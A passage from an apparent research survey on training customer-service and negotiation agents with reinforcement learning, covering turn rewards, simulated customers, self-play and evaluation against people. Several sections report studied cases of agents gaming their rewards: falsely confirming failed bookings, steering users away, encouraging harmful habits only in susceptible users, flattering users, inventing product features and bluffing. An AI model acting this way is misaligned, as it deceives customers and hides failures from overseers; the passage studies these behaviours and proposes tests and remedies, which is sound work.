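Calibration explains little of the substantial improvement from 58.0% to 69.5%. Training that rewarded only the final result had already raised the score to 68.0%, and the remaining 1.5 points amount to three conversations in a test of 200. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters improved from 63.8% to 66.7%, although different calibrated versions scored from 59.1% to 68.0%.

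Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the 14-point gap between 54% and 68% to a lower learning rate in the run with the initial turn rewards, 25% to effort spent on uninformative turns, and only 5% to rewards that pushed in the wrong direction. The study is therefore stronger evidence that careless turn rewards can waste training than that careful ones work better than a reward for the result.

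Their final method also discounts later rewards by 10% per turn. Before the program compares attempts, a final result of 1 counts as 0.9 in the last of nine turns but 0.43 in the second. This may be harmless when the decisive action, such as cancelling the right flight, comes late. It would work badly for the chair buyer, whose costliest mistake came in turn 2.

A developer could run the same check on people's ratings. Before rewarding every apology that raters like, she could see whether apologies are more common in conversations that solved the problem. She would still need to interpret the result. For example, handing a customer to an operator may be associated with failure only because the hardest cases get handed over, and an apology may be worth having even if it doesn't affect the refund.

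### Charging the agent for compensation

An agent can earn a high reward by spending too much, for example by refunding every customer. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meituan, calls such cases "false successes" and penalizes the agent for them.

For each turn, their reward is

final satisfaction + quality of this turn − λ × (1 if the agent took a costly action in this turn, otherwise 0)

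The simulated customer gives a satisfaction score at the end of the conversation. A language model scores each turn 0, 0.5 or 1 on each principle, such as showing empathy or following company rules. The price of a costly action, λ, changes during training. It rises when the agent spends more than the company's budget and falls when the agent spends less, though never below 0. The adjustment also accounts for past overspending and how quickly spending is changing, so that λ doesn't swing back and forth.

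Suppose a company is willing to give vouchers in 20% of conversations, and the agent currently gives them in 35%. The penalty for each voucher might rise from 0.2 to 0.4, so a voucher that adds 0.3 to satisfaction would no longer be worth giving. The company only has to set a budget, which it has probably done already, and never has to decide how much satisfaction a voucher is worth.

But a budget doesn't determine who gets the money. If vouchers raise satisfaction most among customers who shout, the agent can stay within its 20% by giving them to those customers and nothing to the quiet woman with the cracked kettle. The formula also penalizes only the turn in which the agent pays. If a careless reply in turn 2 makes a customer so angry that the agent has to compensate him in turn 6, the penalty applies to turn 6. The careless reply loses reward only through its own quality score and any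 remaining drop in the customer's final satisfaction.

Gao and colleagues report that, in a food-delivery setting, their method solved problems better and at lower cost than imitation learning and other reinforcement learning methods. The simulated customer supplies the satisfaction score, so the agent has learned to score well with that simulator.

### Putting a simulated customer in the loop

Most of these methods rely on a user simulator. For each attempt, the training program gives the simulator a private brief. For example, the customer might want her £32 back for a kettle that arrived cracked, and have an order number that she should give only when asked. The simulator writes her first message, and the agent replies or looks something up. The program adds every message and lookup result to the history until the conversation ends or reaches a turn limit.

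The training update changes only the probabilities of the agent's own words. The simulated customer's words still affect training because the agent responds to them, so a simulator that departs from its instructions changes what the agent learns, even if the reward stays the same.

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how often simulated customers break their instructions. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven different models play the customer in 375 tasks from telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. A language model wrote several criteria for each task from the customer's brief, and a simulator passed only if it met all of them. The agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulator. In 24.4% of the conversations that the agent completed successfully, the simulator had broken its instructions.

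The most common fault was giving information too early. In one telecoms task, the simulated customer opens by volunteering his name and phone number, which the agent was supposed to ask for. Such disclosures barely changed the success rate, but in successful conversations that included them, agents made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, if those that invite early disclosure also need fewer steps.

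An agent trained with such customers could earn full marks without learning to ask for an order number. Jain and Sandhu couldn't measure this plausible risk because they didn't train any agents. Their scores also depend on a language model that wrote and applied the criteria. In the telecoms tasks, a separate check found 54 conversations in which the simulated customer had failed to take a required action, such as changing a phone setting. Of these, 23 had passed every criterion.

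The agent's reward is a poor guide to choosing a customer simulator. In telecoms, the agent earned 0.947 with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, although Sonnet followed its instructions in 47.4% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%. Price is a poor guide too. For 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, simulating the customer would cost about $1,100 with Google's Gemma-31B and $3,600 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Gemma followed its instructions in 84.5% of conversations and Gemini in 86.4%.

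### Teaching simulators to be difficult

A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still be too easy to deal with, because developers train most language models to be helpful. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to play users. They first trained the models to predict what people wrote next in real conversations with AI systems, then used 2,155 conversations in which people had also recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply.

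The researchers used these records to list 13 awkward user behaviours. Most commonly, users judged an answer by a standard they had never mentioned. Other users added requirements after the work was nearly done, refused to answer a clarifying question, or stated something false as though everyone had agreed on it.

The simulator learned these behaviours in customer-support scenarios with a fixed support agent. A false claim had to contradict a recorded fact, and a customer could withhold only information she had. In the kettle case, she might insist, contrary to the shop's policy, that it had promised free replacements, or answer a request for the order number with "just fix it". A third of the scenarios involved no particular difficulty, so that the simulator didn't become unpleasant by default.

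For each conversation, a judge scored how clearly the behaviour appeared (e), whether it came at a suitable moment (p), how natural it seemed (n), and whether it fitted the facts of the scenario (c). The reward was

(2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

and the program halved it if the simulator described the behaviour instead of acting it out. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a simulator that acts convincingly but ignores the facts still gets 0.9. An agent that practises with such a customer could fail for reasons beyond its control, for example because she denies having an order number that her brief contains.

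Phan and colleagues then froze the simulator and used it to train agents on multi-turn tasks. They tested the agents on eight tasks, three of them new, with nine other models playing the user. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54, compared with 26.10 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The MIMESIS-trained agents scored higher with all nine models, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. This suggests that they learned more than the habits of one simulator, although no people took part in this test and the scores leave a lot of room for improvement.

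MIMESIS also helps with credit assignment, because it writes a private thought before each message. After a conversation, another model reads the thought and the customer's next message and writes a short coaching note on the agent's previous reply. A copy of the agent sees the note and recalculates the probability of each word in that reply. Training most strongly reinforces the words that the note made more probable. Adding these notes raised the average score from 29.54 to 31.09. The agent doesn't need the notes after training, but its training depends on thoughts a model invented, and a real customer may have had quite different ones.

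### Frozen opponents and opponents that learn

In negotiation, the practice partner is also trying to win, so the agent's best tactics depend on the partner's. A frozen opponent keeps the same habits throughout training. Suppose a simulated seller asks £120 and always proposes the midpoint between that price and the buyer's offer. An agent that opens at £60 is offered £90, and one that opens at £20 is offered £70. Training will push the opening offer towards zero, which works on this seller but might make a real one end the call.

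In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to choose the buyer's strategy at each turn from a list of 11. GPT-3.5 wrote the buyer's messages, played the seller and judged the outcome. The small model first learned to imitate strategies that people had labelled in recorded negotiations, then practised against the seller, whose model was not updated.

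Practice raised the buyer's average share of the gap between the two target prices from 22.8% to 33.8%, counting failed negotiations as 0, but lowered the deal rate from 66.5% to 61.2%. Dividing the average share by the deal rate shows that the buyer's average share in closed deals rose from about 34% to 55%. After learning to reach agreements by imitating people, the agent learned through practice to hold out for a better price, at the risk of losing some deals.

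Deng and colleagues call this self-play because language models play both sides, but neither the seller nor the model writing the buyer's messages learns anything. In MTPO, self-play means comparing two conversations produced by the same policy. In the stricter sense, the agent bargains against a copy of itself and both improve. A seller that kept losing money by splitting the difference would learn to stop, so opening at £20 would no longer work. The agent would then have to find tactics that still work when its opponent tries to counter them.

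When both agents are learning, they risk adapting to each other instead of to people, as the agents dividing books, hats and balls did when their messages drifted away from human language. They could also develop conventions that make sense only to each other, such as treating any opening price as meaningless.

One compromise is to train the two sides in turns, as when the trained Amazon buyer became the frozen opponent for a new seller. The opponent stays predictable within each round, and the next round can start with a stronger one. Repeated rounds give the agent harder practice, but they may also teach it to treat every customer as a hard bargainer.

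Mixing different opponents guards against that. The data for Car Dealer includes dealers who love giving discounts, others who talk at length about the car's features and others who say very little. Each kind sells well to one kind of buyer but often fails with the rest. A dealer who has to sell to every kind of buyer must work out which kind he is talking to before he offers a discount.

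## Checking for manipulation, false promises and other exploited rewards

An agent that learns to recognise different kinds of buyers could also learn which ones will believe anything it tells them. Training can reward the agent for using this knowledge, because in negotiation and customer service the person who rates the agent is often the person it has just talked to. Unlike the correctness of an arithmetic answer, a customer's rating depends partly on what the agent has led them to believe.

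Customers also tend to rate a conversation before they know the outcome. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle rates the conversation as it ends, and her rating is 1 + 4b, where b is how likely she thinks she is to get her £32 back. The real chance is 60%, because some refunds need a manager's approval. If the agent tells her this, b is 0.6 and the rating is 3.4. If the agent says the money is on its way and she is 95% sure it will arrive, the rating is 4.8. Her chance of getting the refund is the same either way, so training on these ratings favours the false promise.

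OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed its changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

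The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. The user ratings may not have been the only cause, since the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

### Bookings that never happened

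Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the agent tries to book something for a user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. If the agent mentions the error, the user tends to give a thumbs-down.

The agent, a small Llama model from Meta that was already safety-trained, learned to avoid the thumbs-down within a few rounds. Sometimes it told the user that the booking had succeeded, kept asking for details as though nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking if he really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

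A reviewer who reads only the conversation would find nothing wrong with most of these replies, because the error appears only in the tool's log. A support team can test for the problem by making its tools fail on purpose and comparing each of the agent's confirmations with the log.

Another experiment tested whether the agent would treat some users differently. In simulated therapy chats, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. Some users were susceptible, meaning that they rewarded this encouragement, and their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the agent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the agent learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else ordinary advice. It also did this when the backgrounds didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

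This kind of targeting is easy to miss in an audit. If 2% of customers are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from susceptible customers, and needs to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A more efficient test is to send the agent the same request from two invented customers who differ only in their background, then compare the replies.

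Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. They first mixed in ordinary safety data, which did little to reduce the harmful advice even when it made up 75% of the training data. The added data improved the models' scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful-looking conversations before training. This stopped the booking agent from claiming false successes, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking instead.

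Reading the model's private reasoning might not help much either. In the therapy chats, the model almost always justified harmful advice in its reasoning by appealing to the user's well-being.

No real users took part, and the researchers designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable. The experiments show what behavior training can produce when ratings reward dishonesty, but not how often real customers' ratings do. The assumption that ratings reward dishonesty seems fair for the booking task, because real customers can't see a failed tool call either, and few people rate bad news positively.

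### Asking after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with a chatbot that gives shopping advice. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot can see every product's features and price, but the customer has to ask about them.

In training, a larger Llama model played the customer and compared the service from two chatbots. In the standard version, it compared them right after the conversation. In the other version, it first learned whether the product it had chosen met its requirement. The researchers call this *hindsight simulation* because a model supplies the outcome, without a real purchase.

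The customer's gain is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays £500 when £400 would have been enough gets 0.8. In the standard version of the training, satisfaction rose while this gain fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did.

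The researchers then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other. Each participant rated their chatbot from 1 to 5, once before learning how their purchase had turned out and once afterwards.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's gain | −0.16 | 0.43 |
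| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. For the first chatbot, these early ratings had no detectable relationship with what customers gained.

Liang and colleagues explain that the improvement occurs because the chatbot can change what a customer expects, but not the simulated outcome. It therefore gains nothing by overselling, even if the simulation is inaccurate. Suppose the kettle customer gives a 5 if the refund arrives and a 1 if it doesn't. With a 60% chance of a refund, the average rating is 3.4 whatever the chatbot promised, so it can raise that average only by getting more refunds approved.

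This is good evidence for late ratings in a simple setting, although a language model supplied all the ratings used in training. The participants made pretend purchases, so the results didn't affect them. The outcomes were also easy to simulate, because a table of product features determined whether a purchase was suitable. A support department would need payment and delivery records to do the same.

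Late ratings may also miss lost opportunities. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect whether the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable product. For the same reason, late ratings would not penalize the booking agent that discouraged people from travelling.

### A rising score and falling quality

Using professional judges instead of customers removes some of these opportunities, because the agent never interacts with the people whose preferences it learns from. But the agent can still exploit the reward model that predicts those preferences. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues show this in mental-health counselling and short-story writing in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026). They didn't study sales or customer support, so it is uncertain how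 far their results apply there.

For counselling, researchers at the health company Sword Health used a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. They trained the policy with a form of GRPO and regularly tested it in simulated conversations with 50 patients, which a separate language model scored from 1 to 6. The reward model's score kept rising throughout training, but the separate model's score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Scores for stories followed the same pattern, peaking at 58.9 out of 100 and ending at 54.8.

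The replies had also become repetitive. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. Starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, so a rater who sees replies one at a time has no reason to object.

Training over several turns did not fix this, even though the reward model then receives the agent's earlier replies and could detect the repetition. When the researchers had the counsellor write up to four replies to a simulated patient, the independent score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

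Their remedy, *Dynalize*, adds new penalties during training:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties the reply triggers

Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and their scores. It looks for flaws in the replies that the reward model scores highly, and may add one penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the list, and a penalty is removed when no reply in a sample triggers it. Because the penalty is subtracted, adding a constant to all the reward model's scores doesn't change how replies rank, whereas it can change the ranking with Fliggy's multiplied reward.

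With these penalties, the final counselling score was 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the final story score was 60.5 instead of 54.8. Late in training, the counsellor averaged 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without them. Stopping the run without penalties at its best point, 3.69, would have closed 0.30 of that 0.45 gap without using penalties at all. But a developer needs an independent test to know when to stop, because the reward model's score doesn't show that quality has begun to fall.

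Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They expanded the original set of about 30,000 examples with about 15,000 preference pairs aimed at the flaws they had found, and started training again. Quality fell as before, but most of the flaws were different. The repaired reward model was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary test pairs (78.6% vs. 78.5%), so that kind of test doesn't show how a reward model will hold up in training.

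The comparison used a single run of each method, with simulated patients. The model that proposed the penalties also played the patients and judged the conversations, although two other judges agreed with its ranking. For support and sales, a bigger limitation is that none of the method's 20 counselling penalties targets a false promise. They cover habits such as asking several questions at once or explaining a technique at length. A model that reads only the conversation can't tell whether a refund went through, so a company would have to give it the logs as well.

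### Pitches that win buyers

False claims can win purchases as well as good ratings, even though a purchase might seem a more reliable reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. A model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated buyers with different personalities chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the pitch that most buyers preferred. The other also trained it to predict the buyers' comments.

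The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but one trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the case's material.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The sales figure comes from plain imitation, which led the Llama model's pitches to beat the untrained model's in 56.3% of comparisons and raised the share containing a misrepresentation from 2.28% to 2.41%. The 14% rise comes from the second method, with which the pitches won 55.9% of comparisons and the share rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. If the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

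Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with imitation and 1.27% with the second method, but the trained models won only slightly more than half of their comparisons, so these results don't fit a simple trade of honesty for sales either.

El and Zou ran similar experiments with election messages and social media posts. False information in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with the second method, much too large a change to be chance, but fell in Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%. In election messages, it rose for both models with both methods, from between 5% and 6% to between 6% and 7.3%. The claim that competition makes models less honest therefore has some support, but the evidence for sales is weak.

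The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, human participants chose the trained Llama model's product description 520 times, or 56.2%. They only chose between descriptions and didn't buy anything, and El and Zou didn't test whether false claims had helped to persuade them.

### False statements and false beliefs

An earlier paper, *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2022), trained a seller for a simulated fruit stand and penalised it for false claims. The seller had data on the quality of its apples, bananas and oranges and the profit on each, while the buyer knew only which fruit she liked. A simple program checked any claim that a fruit was the best or the worst against the quality scores. The seller lost 2 points for any conversation with a false claim, while the best possible sale earned it 1.

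Without the penalty, the program found between 6 and 41 false claims in 423 test conversations, depending on the stage of training. With the penalty, it never found more than one. But the seller also stopped making true claims of this kind, and at some stages it never used the phrase "the best".

A rough calculation suggests why. Before reinforcement learning, 32 of the seller's 82 claims of this kind were false. With a 2-point penalty for each false claim, the seller lost an average of 0.78 points per claim, and it lost nothing by avoiding the subject. Liao and colleagues then tried adding 0.5 points when the seller used these expressions, which would still leave an average loss of 0.28 points. They also tried halving the penalty. Both versions were unstable, with the seller silent on the subject at some stages and making false claims at others.

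T-Tech's agent became similarly evasive when its reward measured only precision. A penalty for false claims probably works better alongside some credit for true and useful ones.

A seller can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose a house has no garage, and a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. The seller says truthfully that there is plenty of room for a car, meaning the street, and the buyer becomes 90% sure that there is a garage. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, developed a measure for such cases, called *belief misalignment*:

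(error in the listener's beliefs afterwards − error before) / number of the speaker's messages

The error is the distance between the listener's belief and the truth, added up over all the relevant facts. In the example, one message raises the error from 0.5 to 0.9, so it scores 0.4. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs, and the researchers rescale the results to run from 0 to 1.

Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with how much the listener's beliefs changed in either direction, and 0.67 with a count of deceptive messages. With so few conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 may not hold up.

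The researchers then trained a model to persuade buyers to visit a house without misleading them. The table compares it with some of the alternatives they tested. Higher task rewards and lower belief misalignment are better.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, standard chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
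| Llama 8B, imitating filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, PPO against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced deception, but the average reward fell by about a quarter. Abdulhai and colleagues say this wasn't a significant sacrifice in task performance, and the results vary widely between conversations, but a drop of that size would matter to an estate agent. Imitating filtered conversations looks like a better first step, because it halved the misalignment with almost no loss in task performance. Telling a model to be truthful wasn't reliable, since the larger Llama misled buyers more with that instruction than the smaller one did without it.

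The PPO-trained seller was tested on the same measure it was trained on, so it may partly have learned to exploit the model that estimates beliefs. Asking human buyers what they believe before and after a conversation would be a stronger test.

### Bluffs and false statements of fact

A developer who uses such a measure has to decide which facts count. If they include the agent's own price limit, a false "I can go no higher" counts as deception, just as claiming a nonexistent garage does. The fruit-stand rules allowed sellers to mislead buyers, and the penalty covered only the quality of the fruit.

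One view is that false limits are an accepted part of bargaining, and that the chair supplier told that £80 is a final offer can test the claim by refusing. Similarly, according to the official comment on the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, people in a negotiation don't ordinarily take a party's statement of what it would accept as a statement of material fact. Admitting the real limit can also cost a buyer money, as it did for the untrained Amazon buyer that offered its whole budget.

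A false statement about a product or an invented quote from a competitor is hard to defend, because the listener often can't check it. It may also be illegal. El and Zou note that Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices in the United States.

The opposing view is that bargaining customs protect only people who know them. A purchasing manager expects a bluff, but a customer with a broken kettle may hear "£10 is the most we can offer" as a statement of the shop's policy. If that claim is false, she has been misled about a fact that affects her decision. An agent can also repeat the same bluff in thousands of conversations, often with people who have never haggled.

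An agent rewarded for bluffing about prices might also become less truthful about delivery dates. Williams and colleagues didn't test that case, but they found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others.

An agent can protect its limit without lying by offering £80 and declining to say how much further it could go. Requiring this seems better than allowing bluffs in customer support, where people have little reason to expect them. The case against bluffing is weaker between professional negotiators, and a company could reasonably allow it there while penalising false statements about goods, rivals and delivery.

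### Who answers for a chatbot's promise

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a false promise can cost a company money. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within that time. The airline refused because its policy, set out on a page linked in the chatbot's reply, didn't allow claims after travel.

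Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to check one against the other.

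The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, so it didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can intend to deceive. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and other countries may treat such promises differently. But a company would be unwise to assume that a link to the correct policy protects it.

A customer in Moffatt's position would probably have given the chatbot a good rating, since its answer was clear and welcome. Moffatt learned that the promise was false only when the airline refused the claim. To account for such failures in later training, a company can trace each disputed promise to the conversation that produced it and penalise replies that repeat it.

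### A checklist for exploited rewards

A developer can run most of the tests below before choosing a remedy. The last column describes the evidence for the remedy, not for the test.

| Symptom | Test | Remedy | Support for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent confirms actions that failed | Make tools fail on purpose and compare confirmations with the logs | Penalise any confirmation without a matching log entry | Plausible but untested in these experiments; filtering by a judge led to subtler steering |
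| Customers are happy at first and complain later | Ask for a second rating after the outcome | Train on ratings given after real or simulated outcomes | Good for shopping advice, including a test with 200 people; untested in support |
| The reward model's score rises and replies grow alike | Use a separate quality test; count repeated openings and phrases | Stop at the best independent score, or add penalties during training | Good in simulated counselling and story-writing; untested in sales and support |
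| Susceptible customers get worse treatment | Send the same request with different customer backgrounds | Keep exploitable ratings out of the reward | Follows from the cause, but untested; safety data and filtering gave only partial protection |
| The agent invents facts about products | Check claims against product records | Penalise false claims and give credit for useful true ones | Mixed; a penalty alone also silenced true claims |
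| True statements leave a false impression | Ask listeners what they believe before and after | Imitate conversations that don't mislead, or penalise false beliefs | Promising in one simulated task; the penalty lowered task reward |
| The agent misstates its price limit | Compare its words with the recorded limit | Let it decline to reveal the limit | Easy to enforce; its effect on prices is unknown |

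## Testing before release with simulated and human partners

After dealing with false promises and repeated phrases, a developer still has to measure how often the agent does its job. The cheapest method is to have language models play the customers, as they did in training. But a company that requires agents to solve at least 75% of test cases would wrongly release one that solves 78% with simulated customers but would solve only 64% with people.

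Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a gap of about this size on tau-bench, where a program compares the final database with the expected one. They used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout and tested it on all 165 tasks, 115 in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The customers were played by 451 people in the United States. Each participant read a brief, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, chatted with the agent until the task seemed to be over, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Each of 31 language models also played the customer in the same tasks.

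The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, with a top success rate of 77.8%. It did worse with the four models that developers had trained to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models had trouble following complicated instructions. For example, one of them sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

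The gap of 14 points is too large to be chance, though it compares people with whichever of the 31 simulators gave the highest success rate. Some of the gap may come from the participants. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o as the agent and read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40% of the failures with simulators. If a participant overlooks half of the brief, the database ends up in the wrong state however good the agent is. Real customers get confused too, but they have no brief to misread, so role-play probably lowers the success rate with people somewhat.

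### How simulated customers behave

The table shows some of the differences that Zhou and colleagues found between people and GPT-4o in the role of the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contained a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| proposed a different plan | 8.4% | 19.1% |

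In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave them in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, whereas the participant took eight. Another simulator averaged 4.8 names, numbers and email addresses per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

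Simulated customers also complain less. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, a human participant wrote that it was the wrong reservation, and later repeated "wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for not knowing the right one and told the agent to add three bags to another booking. The complaint figures come from matching words across whole conversations, so they don't show how customers react to a particular mistake. But an agent that has dealt only with patient customers has had little practice at recovering from its errors.

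Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Stronger models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

One of the six measures concerns the results of the conversations instead of their style. It sorts tasks by difficulty and calculates

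outcome gap = sum of (share of tasks at each difficulty) × |success with the simulator − success with people|

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With a simulator, the agent solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. With people, it solves 80% and 40%. Both averages are 60%, but the outcome gap is 10 points. As a simulator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an outcome gap of about 8 points, as small as the gap between groups of people, but its overall index was only 60.3. A simulator can therefore produce roughly the right success rate even if its customers write nothing like real ones. Such a simulator would be useful for comparing success rates, but not for testing how the agent handles anger.

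Telling the simulator to behave more like a person made it less realistic overall when the researchers tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the outcome gap grew from 18 to 29 points.

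Training a simulator may work better than giving it instructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, rewarded a small model when a judge could not tell its message from one that a particular person had written. Human raters who saw both messages picked the model's as the real one 57% of the time in ordinary chats with AI systems, and about half the time in Reddit discussions. The experiment tested single messages and didn't include customer support. A simulated customer can sound human in every message and still give the order number too early, so a developer would also need to check the outcome gap.

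### Customers, judges and the database

In the same study, participants rated the agent after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much higher than people did. Its average was 1.11 points higher on whether the agent seemed human-like, on a scale with a 2-point range (no, partially, yes), and 0.83 points higher on whether the customer would use the agent again, on a five-point scale. But it rated the agent slightly lower than people did on whether it had completed the task, by 0.15 points. Zhou and colleagues examined only GPT-5.1 in this detail, although they report similar patterns in other models.

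The test may exaggerate how robotic the agent seemed. The chat window showed participants some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and database searches, and some participants said this made its replies look wordy. Customers of a real shop wouldn't normally see the reasoning or searches.

Customers' judgments also differed sharply from the program's scores. Customers considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored 0, and failed or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored 1. On these figures, the program's score would barely help predict a customer's judgment. If the overall success rate of 63.6% covers all 495 conversations, customers' judgments differed from the score in about 127 of the roughly 180 conversations scored 0 and about 104 of the roughly 315 scored 1.

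The program may have been right in some of the 231 cases. A customer can't see the database, so she may believe a false confirmation. A participant who forgot part of the brief may be content with a result that the program rejects. But the program is wrong if the agent found a second acceptable solution, or if the expected database contains an error. Conversations can also score 1 when the agent refused a request as company policy required, which customers may not regard as success. The survey had a separate option for clearly explained refusals, and 81% of those conversations scored 1.

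Someone should read the conversations in which the customer was satisfied but the database was wrong. Each one contains a false belief, a misread brief or a fault in the test. Averaging the satisfaction and database scores would hide these cases.

The study had only three people per task, too few to estimate a reliable human success rate for each one. It also tested only one agent with people. The researchers repeated the test using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulators, but no people. The simulators' ranking stayed much the same.

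### Differences between groups of customers

An average success rate can also hide poor service to some customers. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and gave each person four of 18 tau-bench shopping tasks. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Most groups had about 40 participants.

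The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first American group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Success rates varied less between countries, from 43.5% in Kenya to 46.2% in India, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

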